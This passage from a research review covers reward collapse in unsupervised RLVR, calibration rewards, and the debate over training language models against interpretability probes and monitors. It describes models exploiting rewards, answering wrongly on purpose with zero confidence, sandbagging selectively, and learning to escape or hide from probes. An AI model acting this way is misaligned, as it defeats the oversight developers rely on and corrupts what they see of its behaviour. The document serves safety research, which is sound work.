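He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested five such rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, using about 17,000 mathematics problems. Under majority voting, accuracy on three sets of competition problems at first matched or beat that of a model trained with the correct answers, but then fell while the voting reward kept rising. With the most stable settings they could find, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the data.

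Part of the early gain may come from sharpening alone. He et al. measured accuracy as an average over 32 sampled answers per problem, and in the table above that kind of average rises without any new knowledge. They also cite earlier work that attributes early gains to learning the right output format.

The five rewards failed in different ways:

- Self-certainty and majority voting declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.
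- Multiplying the probabilities of all tokens favoured short texts, so answers became too brief.
- Both entropy-based rewards average over tokens, and the model raised the average by repeating highly probable text.

Brevity and repetition are the same kind of exploit as the stock phrases in the Countdown study. In each case, the policy learned to produce text that scores well for reasons unrelated to the answer.

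To see sharpening on individual questions, He and colleagues trained on four problems one at a time, with 1,024 sampled answers per step. The most common answer's share of the samples rose from 7% to 15% at the start to 80% to 91% after 20 steps, and was above 98% after 50. They also trained on each of 25 problems separately, with the length-averaged log π(y) as the reward. The model's most likely answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it had started with.

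They also prove that if the most common answer to a question never changes, its share of samples converges to 1. This explains confident errors, but not the full collapse. If every question kept its most common answer, accuracy on the training questions would level off at the share of questions where that answer was right. But He and colleagues define collapse as the point where the voting reward agrees with the true reward on fewer than 1% of samples. The two rewards agree on every sample of a question whose most common answer is right, so at that point the most common answer must be wrong on nearly every question, including many where it was originally right. Something the model learned on some questions must have spread to others, perhaps a stock answer that many samples could easily agree on.

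Such spreading can also help. The researchers trained separately on six problems, chosen because the highest-scoring attempt was mostly wrong. In each case, two other problems went from wrong to right. They also trained on 32 problems chosen because nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and accuracy on two of the competition sets still improved. An early gain is therefore poor evidence that the reward identifies correct answers.

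### What predicts the collapse

With 32 or 128 training problems, the model stayed stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more it collapsed. With 32 problems, the KL divergence from the original model reached only 0.057, about half its value with 512. He and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. They therefore consider these rewards safe for adapting a model to a small test set.

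The paper's results suggest that both the model's starting point and engineering choices affect when a collapse comes, although the paper concludes that only the starting point does. Splitting each batch into single-example updates, so that most updates used outdated votes, caused a collapse within 20 steps. Sampling 32 answers per question caused one within 180 steps, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps, which the small weight may explain. For a reward of 0 or 1, the penalized optimum multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by e^(1/β), where β is the weight. That factor is e^200 here, so the penalty barely constrains the optimum.

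Models also differed widely in how soon they collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, but a similar Qwen model fine-tuned on another model's reasoning did not collapse during the run. Across seven models, those that lasted longer before collapsing also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. The models collapsed in much the same order when the researchers changed settings to speed up the collapse. The researchers propose using a short run of this kind to choose which model to train, since it needs no correct answers and uses less than a fifth of the tokens.

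They attribute the differences to how well each model's confidence matches correctness at the start. That is plausible, but they measure this match only indirectly, through gains from ordinary training. A direct test would measure the AUROC of each model's confidence before training and check whether it predicts the collapse. Their claim that every method eventually collapses also goes beyond the data. Self-certainty stayed stable in several settings, though it barely improved accuracy.

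### Rewards with some outside evidence

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), argues that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. Two experiments show the effect of adding a little more of that evidence.

In one study, He and colleagues trained models on Countdown and had them check whether each equation was valid and reached the target. The checker's agreement with the truth dropped around step 200, as the policy tried to exploit it, but then recovered to above 0.5, and true accuracy rose throughout. This checker could catch a wrong equation because it saw the equation, whereas the probe in the earlier Countdown study read the reasoning before the model wrote one. Checking arithmetic is also much easier than finding the solution. Even so, the base model succeeded with only one of two checker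 prompts, while an instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.

*Know When to Explore* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adds a small certainty term to the reward for correct answers. The policy tries each problem 16 times. If it fails more than 40% of the time, certainty lowers the reward, which encourages new approaches. Otherwise, certainty raises it. The printed formula for certainty has the opposite sign from this description, which follows the paper's text. On Qwen2.5-7B, the method improved accuracy by 2.9 points on AIME 2024 and 1.3 points on AIME 2025, compared with training on correctness alone. Each exam has only 30 problems, so the gains are uncertain. Li and colleagues designed the method to improve exploration, but it also pushes confidence up where the model succeeds and down where it fails, which is the direction calibration requires.

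### Three conditions for an honest reward

A more direct approach is to have the model state a confidence c along with its answer and to reward the two together. Let the reward be f(c) for a correct answer and g(c) for a wrong one. If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected reward is

E(c, p) = p·f(c) + (1 − p)·g(c)

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, give three conditions under which a model can't gain by answering wrongly on purpose:

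1. Higher confidence raises the reward for a correct answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
2. For every p, the expected reward is highest when the model states c = p. This makes the reward a proper scoring rule.
3. An honest model's expected reward, E(p, p), rises with p, so becoming more accurate always pays.

Tan and colleagues prove that the second condition implies the first. The third condition rules out deliberate errors. Under a proper scoring rule, the slope of E(p, p) is f(p) − g(p). Since f rises with confidence and g falls, this difference is smallest at zero confidence. The third condition therefore holds everywhere if a correct answer at zero confidence gets at least as much reward as a wrong one.

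Take a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus k times the squared error of the stated confidence. Then

f(c) = 1 − k(1 − c)² and g(c) = −kc²

An honest model's expected squared error is p(1 − p), so its expected reward is p − kp(1 − p). With k = 1 this is p², and with k = 2 it is p(2p − 1). A model can always get a reward of 0 by writing something certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

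| Chance of being right | Honest attempt, k = 1 | Honest attempt, k = 2 | Deliberate error, confidence 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.13 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0 |

With k = 2, a deliberate error gets a higher reward than an honest answer whenever p is below 0.5. The check at zero confidence leads to the same conclusion, because f(0) = 1 − k is below g(0) = 0 for any k above 1. But gradual training may not lead to deliberate errors from every starting point, because the reward for honest answers is lowest at p = 0.25. A model at 0.4 still increases its reward by answering slightly better, while a model at 0.2 does so by answering slightly worse.

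Rewarding calibration alone is worse still. If the reward is just −(squared error), a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of zero when p is 1 or 0. The model can therefore earn the maximum reward by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence, which is far easier than giving answers that are certain to be right.

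Mehul Damani and colleagues designed the version with k = 1 and proved that it encourages both accuracy and calibration. Tan and colleagues extended the proof to rewards in which the bonus for a correct answer varies with confidence. They also showed that models exploit the unsafe versions in practice, which Damani and colleagues had not clearly observed.

The safe version can be read as a game with a random threshold. Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed scoring a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), which makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. Suppose t is drawn at random, with density 2(1 − t), after the model has stated its confidence c. If c is below t, the model abstains and gets 0. Otherwise, its answer is scored by this rule. Averaged over t, the score is exactly the k = 1 reward. A model that states zero confidence always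 abstains and gets 0, so an honest attempt with any chance of success does better on average. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their conditions is a weighted mixture of such games, plus fixed amounts for correct and wrong answers.

### Deliberate errors in practice

They tested these rewards on several models, mainly Qwen2.5-3B, using two sets of mathematics problems (BigMath and DeepMath-103K) and HotpotQA. They also made a version of HotpotQA with two of each question's source texts removed, which makes a question much harder if the missing texts contained the answer. The table gives accuracy after training. Log-1 is a reward for correctness plus a logarithmic score for confidence, and it fails the third condition. The hybrid reward, with f(c) = c and g(c) = c + log(1 − c), meets all three.

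| Test questions | Correctness only | k = 1 | k = 2 | Log-1 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 93.9% | 95.1% |
| BigMath, medium | 75.5% | 74.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% | 74.6% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% | 31.7% |
| DeepMath-103K, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.1% |
| DeepMath-103K, medium | 39.4% | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.6% |
| DeepMath-103K, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 29.2% |
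| Modified HotpotQA, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% | 61.1% |
| Modified HotpotQA, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% | 40.0% |
| Modified HotpotQA, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% | 19.2% |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 64.4% |

Rewarding calibration alone, with either a squared or a logarithmic score, reduced accuracy to nearly zero on every set. With k = 2, accuracy on DeepMath-103K was at most 0.04%. On the modified HotpotQA, the same reward cut accuracy by a relative 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, which suggests that the model gave up selectively. By the end of training, models that exploited a reward sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

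Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when such gaming appears, but a rough calculation fits much of the pattern. Take the accuracy from correctness-only training as p and compute p(2p − 1) for each group. On BigMath, honest attempts would earn 0.87 on easy questions and 0.38 on medium ones, so trying pays well on most of the set. On DeepMath-103K, they would earn 0.03 on easy questions and less than zero on the others, so a general habit of giving up costs almost nothing. Hard BigMath questions are the exception. The estimate there is −0.11, yet accuracy held up. The model may not have been able to tell those questions apart from ones worth trying, whereas a missing source text is easy to notice. (Group averages hide differences between questions and understate the honest payoff, so the figures are only a guide.)

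Meeting the conditions isn't always enough. The hybrid reward meets them, but it lowered accuracy on DeepMath-103K by 13 to 20 points, although in theory a model gains nothing by failing. The conditions describe the best policy, and an overconfident model starts far from it. In these experiments, the highest confidence a model could state counted as 0.995, and a wrong answer at that level earned −4.3 under the hybrid reward. An overconfident model would need to be right 81% of the time to average a reward of zero, while giving up with zero confidence carries almost no penalty. Stating honest confidence would earn more than giving up, but the model may learn to give up first.

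Safe rewards differ in how they penalize overconfidence and excess caution. The k = 1 reward penalizes a model equally for being 0.2 too confident and 0.2 too cautious, while the hybrid penalizes overconfidence more. Training with either reward left Qwen2.5-3B well calibrated on BigMath, while training on correctness alone left it the most overconfident of the models compared. Rewarding correctness alone meets the weak form of the three conditions because it gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly, but it also gives no incentive to state an honest confidence.

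### An early confidence branch

Confidence scores that became useless during training were a problem before large language models. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, added a second output, called a confidence branch, to an image classifier. During training, its value c controlled how much of a hint the classifier received. If the classifier gave the true class a probability q, the loss used

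q′ = c·q + (1 − c)

in its place. The total loss was −log q′ − λ log c, so low confidence brought a large hint at a price set by λ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best confidence for each image as λ/((1 + λ)(1 − q)), capped at 1. With λ = 0.1, an image with q = 0.5 gets a confidence of 0.18, so c is not a calibrated probability. Any image with q above 0.91 gets a confidence of 1. As the classifier learns its training images, q rises above 0.91 for nearly all of them, and the branch outputs 1 for everything.

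DeVries and Taylor prevented this by setting a budget for the average of −log c. When the average falls below the budget, λ falls, reducing the penalty for hints, and the branch again uses them on the hardest images. When the average is above the budget, λ rises. The adjustable penalty in the hallucination study similarly keeps retractions near a chosen rate.

### Training a P(IK) head with the answers

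Kadavath and colleagues trained their P(IK) head on a fixed record of right and wrong answers, so its loss could not reward the model for giving wrong answers. That protection would disappear if engineers trained the head and the answers together and included the head's calibration in the reward for each answer.

P(IK) depends only on the question, so c is the same for every attempt the policy makes at it. What matters for the answers is how much more a correct attempt earns than a wrong one. With the squared-error reward, this is

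f(c) − g(c) = 1 − k + 2kc

| P(IK) score | Correctness only | k = 1 | k = 2 | Calibration only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

A negative value means that training makes correct answers less likely. With k = 2, this happens on any question the head scores below 0.25. As the policy's success rate on the question falls, an accurate head lowers its score, which increases the incentive to fail. The head's calibration would look excellent because its prediction of failure would come true.

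With k = 1 the value is never negative, but it is small on the questions the model finds hardest. At a score of 0.05, a correct answer gets a reward only 0.1 higher than a wrong one, so the policy may learn slowly there. Standard GRPO would largely remove this difference between hard and easier questions, because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group of attempts. The same division would strengthen the harmful incentive when the value is slightly negative. Tan and colleagues left this division out of their training, and their models wrote confidence as text, so these effects on a head are predictions.

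It is probably safest to reward answers only for correctness and to train the head with a proper scoring rule on the policy's latest answers. The head's loss then takes each answer's correctness as fixed, so it gives the policy no incentive to answer wrongly. The loss can still make answers worse if its gradient reaches the shared weights, as happened when Obeso and colleagues trained adapters without a KL penalty. Using the latest answers also keeps the labels from going stale as the model learns, a problem that may have hurt TruthRL.

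Proper scoring also rewards the head for giving easy questions higher confidence than hard ones, because giving every question the same confidence earns a worse Brier score. As with other self-knowledge probes, the head could do this by detecting difficulty alone. The scoring rule also depends on accurate grades. If the grader regularly accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the best-scoring head will be confident about those answers too.

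## Does training on a monitor destroy it? The argument premise by premise

Many AI safety researchers think nobody should train a model on what interpretability tools, such as probes, read from its internals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the argument in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal. He wrote that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," because training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

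In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule and called the practice it prohibits "the most forbidden technique". Steven Byrnes (2026) quotes the rule in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. It applies when an AI produces an output X by some method M, and developers analyse M with a technique T: "You train on [X]. Only [X]. Never [M], never [T]." Mowshowitz argues that developers rely on T to find out when a model misbehaves, and that training on T teaches the model to defeat it.

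Both writers had misaligned or misbehaving AI in mind, not models that get a date wrong. To cover a self-knowledge probe as well, the argument needs four premises:

1. Training on a score rewards whatever improves the score.
2. Escaping the probe is at least as easy to learn as the wanted behaviour.
3. Once the model has escaped the probe, the score no longer informs anyone.
4. No independent check remains.

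If all four premises hold, the model will still misbehave and its developers will have no way to notice. Yudkowsky's claim is weaker, since he expects some of each effect and doesn't say which is larger.

### Whatever improves the score

The first premise is hard to dispute. Neither term of the policy gradient derived earlier contains correctness, only the score. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, accepts this but doubts that it singles out internals. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) points out that all training optimizes a proxy. A human rater's approval is also a score that a model can raise without deserving it, and he sees no basic reason to allow the one and forbid the other. (John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, starts from the same fact and concludes that training on human ratings is a mistake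 too, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good.)

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) reproduces a comment in which Bronson Schoen replied to Nanda. CoT is short for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Schoen argued that a developer who trains on outputs can still inspect the written reasoning and then the activations, whereas one who trains on the activations and stops seeing bad behaviour has nothing further to inspect. This is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend mainly on the fourth premise.

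Byrnes raises a different objection, that a reward can depend on something inside a system without being able to rewrite it. His example is compassion. People feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward must respond to a belief. But they don't learn to believe that the friend is fine, because (on his account) prediction errors update beliefs while reward updates desires. This separation would stop training from directly building a way around the alarm. Byrnes later added the correction that if a plan to deceive without triggering the alarm already exists, and the system happens to try it, reward will reinforce it.

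Language models have no such separation, and Byrnes thinks that training them on interpretability tools in the straightforward way is almost certainly a very bad idea. A frozen reader gives a little of the same protection, since the reward can't alter the activations it scores. A commenter on his post suggested applying probe-based updates only to the weights responsible for desires, but it isn't clear that a language model has such weights.

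### Is escaping easier than improving?

Models can learn to escape a monitor, as OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* reports. But the second premise is about relative ease, and Nanda thinks it often fails. Gradient descent tends to find the easiest solution. If a model can only do well by breaking the probe, the probe has to be very robust. If the model can also do well honestly, the probe only has to be harder to beat than the honest way is to learn, which is a much weaker requirement.

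The blogger williawa makes a related argument in *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026). Suppose an accurate probe flags 16 of a model's 32 attempts as cheating. Nearly all of the other 16 passed because they were honest, so reinforcing them mostly reinforces honesty. This argument applies when the probe is used only as a reward. Williawa expects the technique to fail when the gradient passes through the probe, because rotating one representation is much easier than changing a complicated behaviour.

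This argument is about how common escapes are at the start and leaves out how much reward they get. Suppose 50% of a model's answers are honest, 47.5% are inventions that the probe catches, and 2.5% are inventions that it misses. Suppose also that the penalty eliminates the caught inventions. Under the KL-penalized objective, the ratio of missed inventions to honest answers is then multiplied by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is how much more reward a missed invention gets than an honest answer. The table uses β = 0.05.

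| Extra reward for a missed invention (Δ) | Missed inventions after training |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.7% |
| 0 | 4.8% |
| 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 73% |

The same probe, which starts out catching 95% of inventions, can lead to a good result or a terrible one depending on a small difference in reward. These results are the optima, and a short training run might not get near them. Williawa also concedes that the argument probably fails against a superintelligence that reasons about how to subvert the probe.

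*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes an abstract by Kaufmann and colleagues, who sort rewards in a similar way. They split the reward into a part for the output and a part for the written reasoning, and ask whether the two are aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. They predicted that only conflict would make the reasoning harder to monitor, and found that it did. By analogy, a self-knowledge probe is most at risk if the rest of the reward favours answering confidently when the model doesn't know the answer.

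Self-knowledge seems at first to be a favourable case, because a model that lacks an answer can always say so without learning anything new. Early in training, the policy that Prasad and colleagues trained did roughly this, retracting far more claims than it corrected.

But admitting ignorance helps only if the probe scores the admission well. A hallucination probe should, because "I don't know" contains no claim to flag. There is no reason to expect this of a probe for correct answers, and P(IK) stays the same whatever the model replies. With no honest alternative to solving the puzzles, Yeung and Ramaswamy's Countdown model learned to sound right instead of solving more of them. There are signs of similar behavior in ordinary use. Ryan Greenblatt's list of failings in current models, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* repeats, includes overselling incomplete work and never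 expressing uncertainty about its quality.

Even with the right kind of probe, the reward for admitting ignorance has to be set with care. Suppose any answer that the probe doesn't flag earns 1, a flagged answer earns 0, and an admission earns a. If the model has a chance p of being right and the probe misses a share m of wrong answers, a guess earns on average

p + (1 − p)·m

ignoring false alarms. With p = 0.1 and m = 0.4 this is 0.46, so a = 0.5 is enough to make admitting ignorance worthwhile. If the policy then finds wording that raises m to 0.8, a guess earns 0.82 and the incentive reverses. Setting a = 0.9 from the start would prevent this, but while m is still 0.4 the model would do best to decline every question on which its chance of being right is below 83%. Self-knowledge is therefore a favourable case only while the probe's miss rate stays low, and training can change the miss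 rate.

### A spoiled probe and lost information

The third premise is mostly right about the probe used in training. Training selects for good scores whether or not the model has improved, so a good score afterwards is weak evidence either way.

The model may still contain the information when the original probe fails. In experiments by Fel and colleagues and by Libon and colleagues, refitted probes worked well even where the original probe had failed. Byrnes makes the same point in reply to a commenter. In the failure that Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz describe, an accurate representation still exists, but the tool can't detect it.

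So what matters is whether anyone can find the information again. Nanda is fairly hopeful because interpretability includes many techniques, which may not all fail together. If linear probes break, nonlinear ones may still work. He would train against a frozen probe and fit a new one at the end. He worries more about refitting the probe every hundred steps or so, which he expects to make the model's representations hard for any probe to read.

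One commenter disputed this, arguing that a model that has already moved some information to a place where a new linear probe could find it will probably do the same next time, so refitting again is no riskier than refitting the first time. Nanda replied that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on whether the information can be probed at all. The evidence doesn't settle the disagreement. Frequent deletion drove the information into a nonlinear form in Fel and colleagues' small artificial network, but their language models showed little sign of this.

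Refitting a probe is easier for self-knowledge than for deception, because questions with known answers supply fresh labels. We have no comparable labels for whether a model is secretly working against its developers. Still, refitting can't be expected to catch errors that probes already missed. Cheang and colleagues studied errors based on real associations, which were hard to detect before any training against the probe and will probably be hard to detect after it.

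### Checks that stay out of training

In a comment on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agrees with Nanda that no strong principle separates training on behaviour from training on written reasoning. But he says developers must keep some test of what the model is really thinking out of training, and must not train on anything remotely similar to it. He considers the chain of thought the best candidate for that test.

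Matt MacDermott illustrates why it matters so much whether a test stays out, in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025). Suppose only 10% of a developer's ideas for training a model produce an aligned one, meaning one that does what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but it is easy to get round in training. If the developer penalizes models for failing the test, they all learn to pass, and still only 10% are aligned. If the developer instead discards every model that fails, the share of aligned models among those that pass is

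(0.1 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

The 10% figure for training depends on the second premise, that the test is easy to get around. Discarding models is also expensive, because only 18% of them pass and the developer needs between five and six full training runs for each one accepted. The 50% figure holds only if the ideas come from a fixed list, since a developer who designs each new run based on the last test result is optimizing against the test by hand.

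*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, rejects a sharp division between training and validation measures because nearly everything in an ordinary training objective already correlates with alignment to some degree. It recommends training on some proxies and holding out others, since the choice of what to hold out determines how well a developer can measure alignment and how much retraining will cost.

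That correlation is also the main difficulty with Kokotajlo's condition. Suppose a developer trains against one hallucination probe and keeps another in reserve, and each catches 80 of 100 false claims before training. Training leaves only false claims of the kind that the first probe misses. If the reserve probe caught 16 of the 20 claims the first one missed, it should still catch about 80% of what remains. If it caught only 4 of those 20, it will catch about 20%, even though its overall catch rate before training was the same.

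Two probes trained on the same activations and labels may well share most of their blind spots. Wehner and Fritz's ensembles suggest that this can happen even when the probes point in different directions. Shared labels are a problem even for a check outside the model, as in the hallucination study, where Gemini was both labeller and grader.

Developers can also accidentally put training pressure on a check they meant to hold out. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that this can happen in many ways and can make evaluations radically misleading.

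The best independent check on self-knowledge is outside the model. A developer who has trained on the activations can still look up a date that the model gives. This largely answers Schoen's worry for questions with known answers. It doesn't help with questions whose answers nobody can check, which are the ones where a probe would be most valuable. The chain of thought may not help much there either, because a mere mistake involves no bad intention that could show up in it.

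### Research, frontier use and method

Nanda defends research on these methods, but says he doesn't know whether using them on the most capable models would do more good than harm. He wants to find out how much harder a probe is to break without gradients, and whether a new probe works on a model trained against an old one. He also questions how much there is to protect, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector and regards the use of interpretability in audits so far as experimental. Goodfire's *Intentional design* is more ambitious. It describes current training as expensive guesswork, in which developers train first and evaluate afterwards, and presents interpretability as the basis for designing models deliberately.

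Several critics who commented on Nanda's post object mainly to the technique's use at frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models. One said the criticism of Goodfire was about the possibility that it would sell such methods to those companies. Schoen expects laboratories to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it hides misbehaviour, and he thinks the burden of proof should be the other way round. Nanda replied that hidden misbehaviour would be easy to show and that others would do the research. He also thinks laboratories won't rebuild their complicated training systems unless they expect a large gain. Another commenter estimated that the engineering would take a few days. If that is right, the effort required won't do much to deter laboratories, and Schoen's concern stands.

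Others say the answer depends on the method. Williawa ranks four methods from worst to best: passing the gradient through the probe, using its score as a reward, reading the text with a frozen copy, and separating beliefs from desires as Byrnes proposes. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours training on some proxies, and prefers targeted responses over a plain penalty. For example, developers could have a model describe the misbehaviour in general terms, derive a principle from the description, and train on that principle.

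*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes training on internals only once. Repeated rounds would work like natural selection, because ordinary training would keep producing bad behaviours and only the well-hidden ones would survive. Developers would evaluate the model before this step, so the step couldn't compromise the evaluations, but the evaluations also couldn't show what the step did. Training on a self-knowledge probe is meant to change the model's answers, so the model needs testing afterwards too.

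### Conditions for a self-knowledge probe

For someone who wants to train with a self-knowledge probe anyway, these arguments and the earlier experiments suggest the following conditions.

1. Grade random samples of the model's answers against sources that had no part in labelling the probe's data. Use one sample during training and open another only at the end, because a sample that guides decisions gradually stops being independent.
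2. Reward only a score that reads the whole answer. P(IK) can't favour one answer over another, and the Countdown probe could not see the equation.
3. Give admissions of ignorance a reward, and check the probe's miss rate as training proceeds. If the miss rate rises, a reward that made honesty worthwhile at the start may no longer do so.
4. Fit the probe on plenty of wrong answers that sound confident and right answers that sound hesitant. Otherwise it may learn the style, which a policy can copy more quickly than it can learn to be right.
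5. Have a frozen reader score the text, with no gradient through the probe. The policy can then raise its score only through its wording.
6. Before training, set aside a second probe with different labels, and test it on the false claims that the first probe misses. Its overall accuracy gives little idea of how it will do once those are the claims that remain.
7. Save enough labelling effort to fit a new probe at the end, on answers that the trained model has written. The old probe may have drifted for ordinary reasons, and old labels may no longer describe what the model knows.
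8. Stop when the probe's score keeps rising and graded accuracy does not. The grading has to be frequent, because the two can diverge almost at once, as in one of the Countdown runs.
9. Where nobody can grade the answers, keep the probe out of the reward and use it only to decide when to abstain or search. Without grades, a policy that has become more honest and one that has learned to fool the probe would produce the same rising score.
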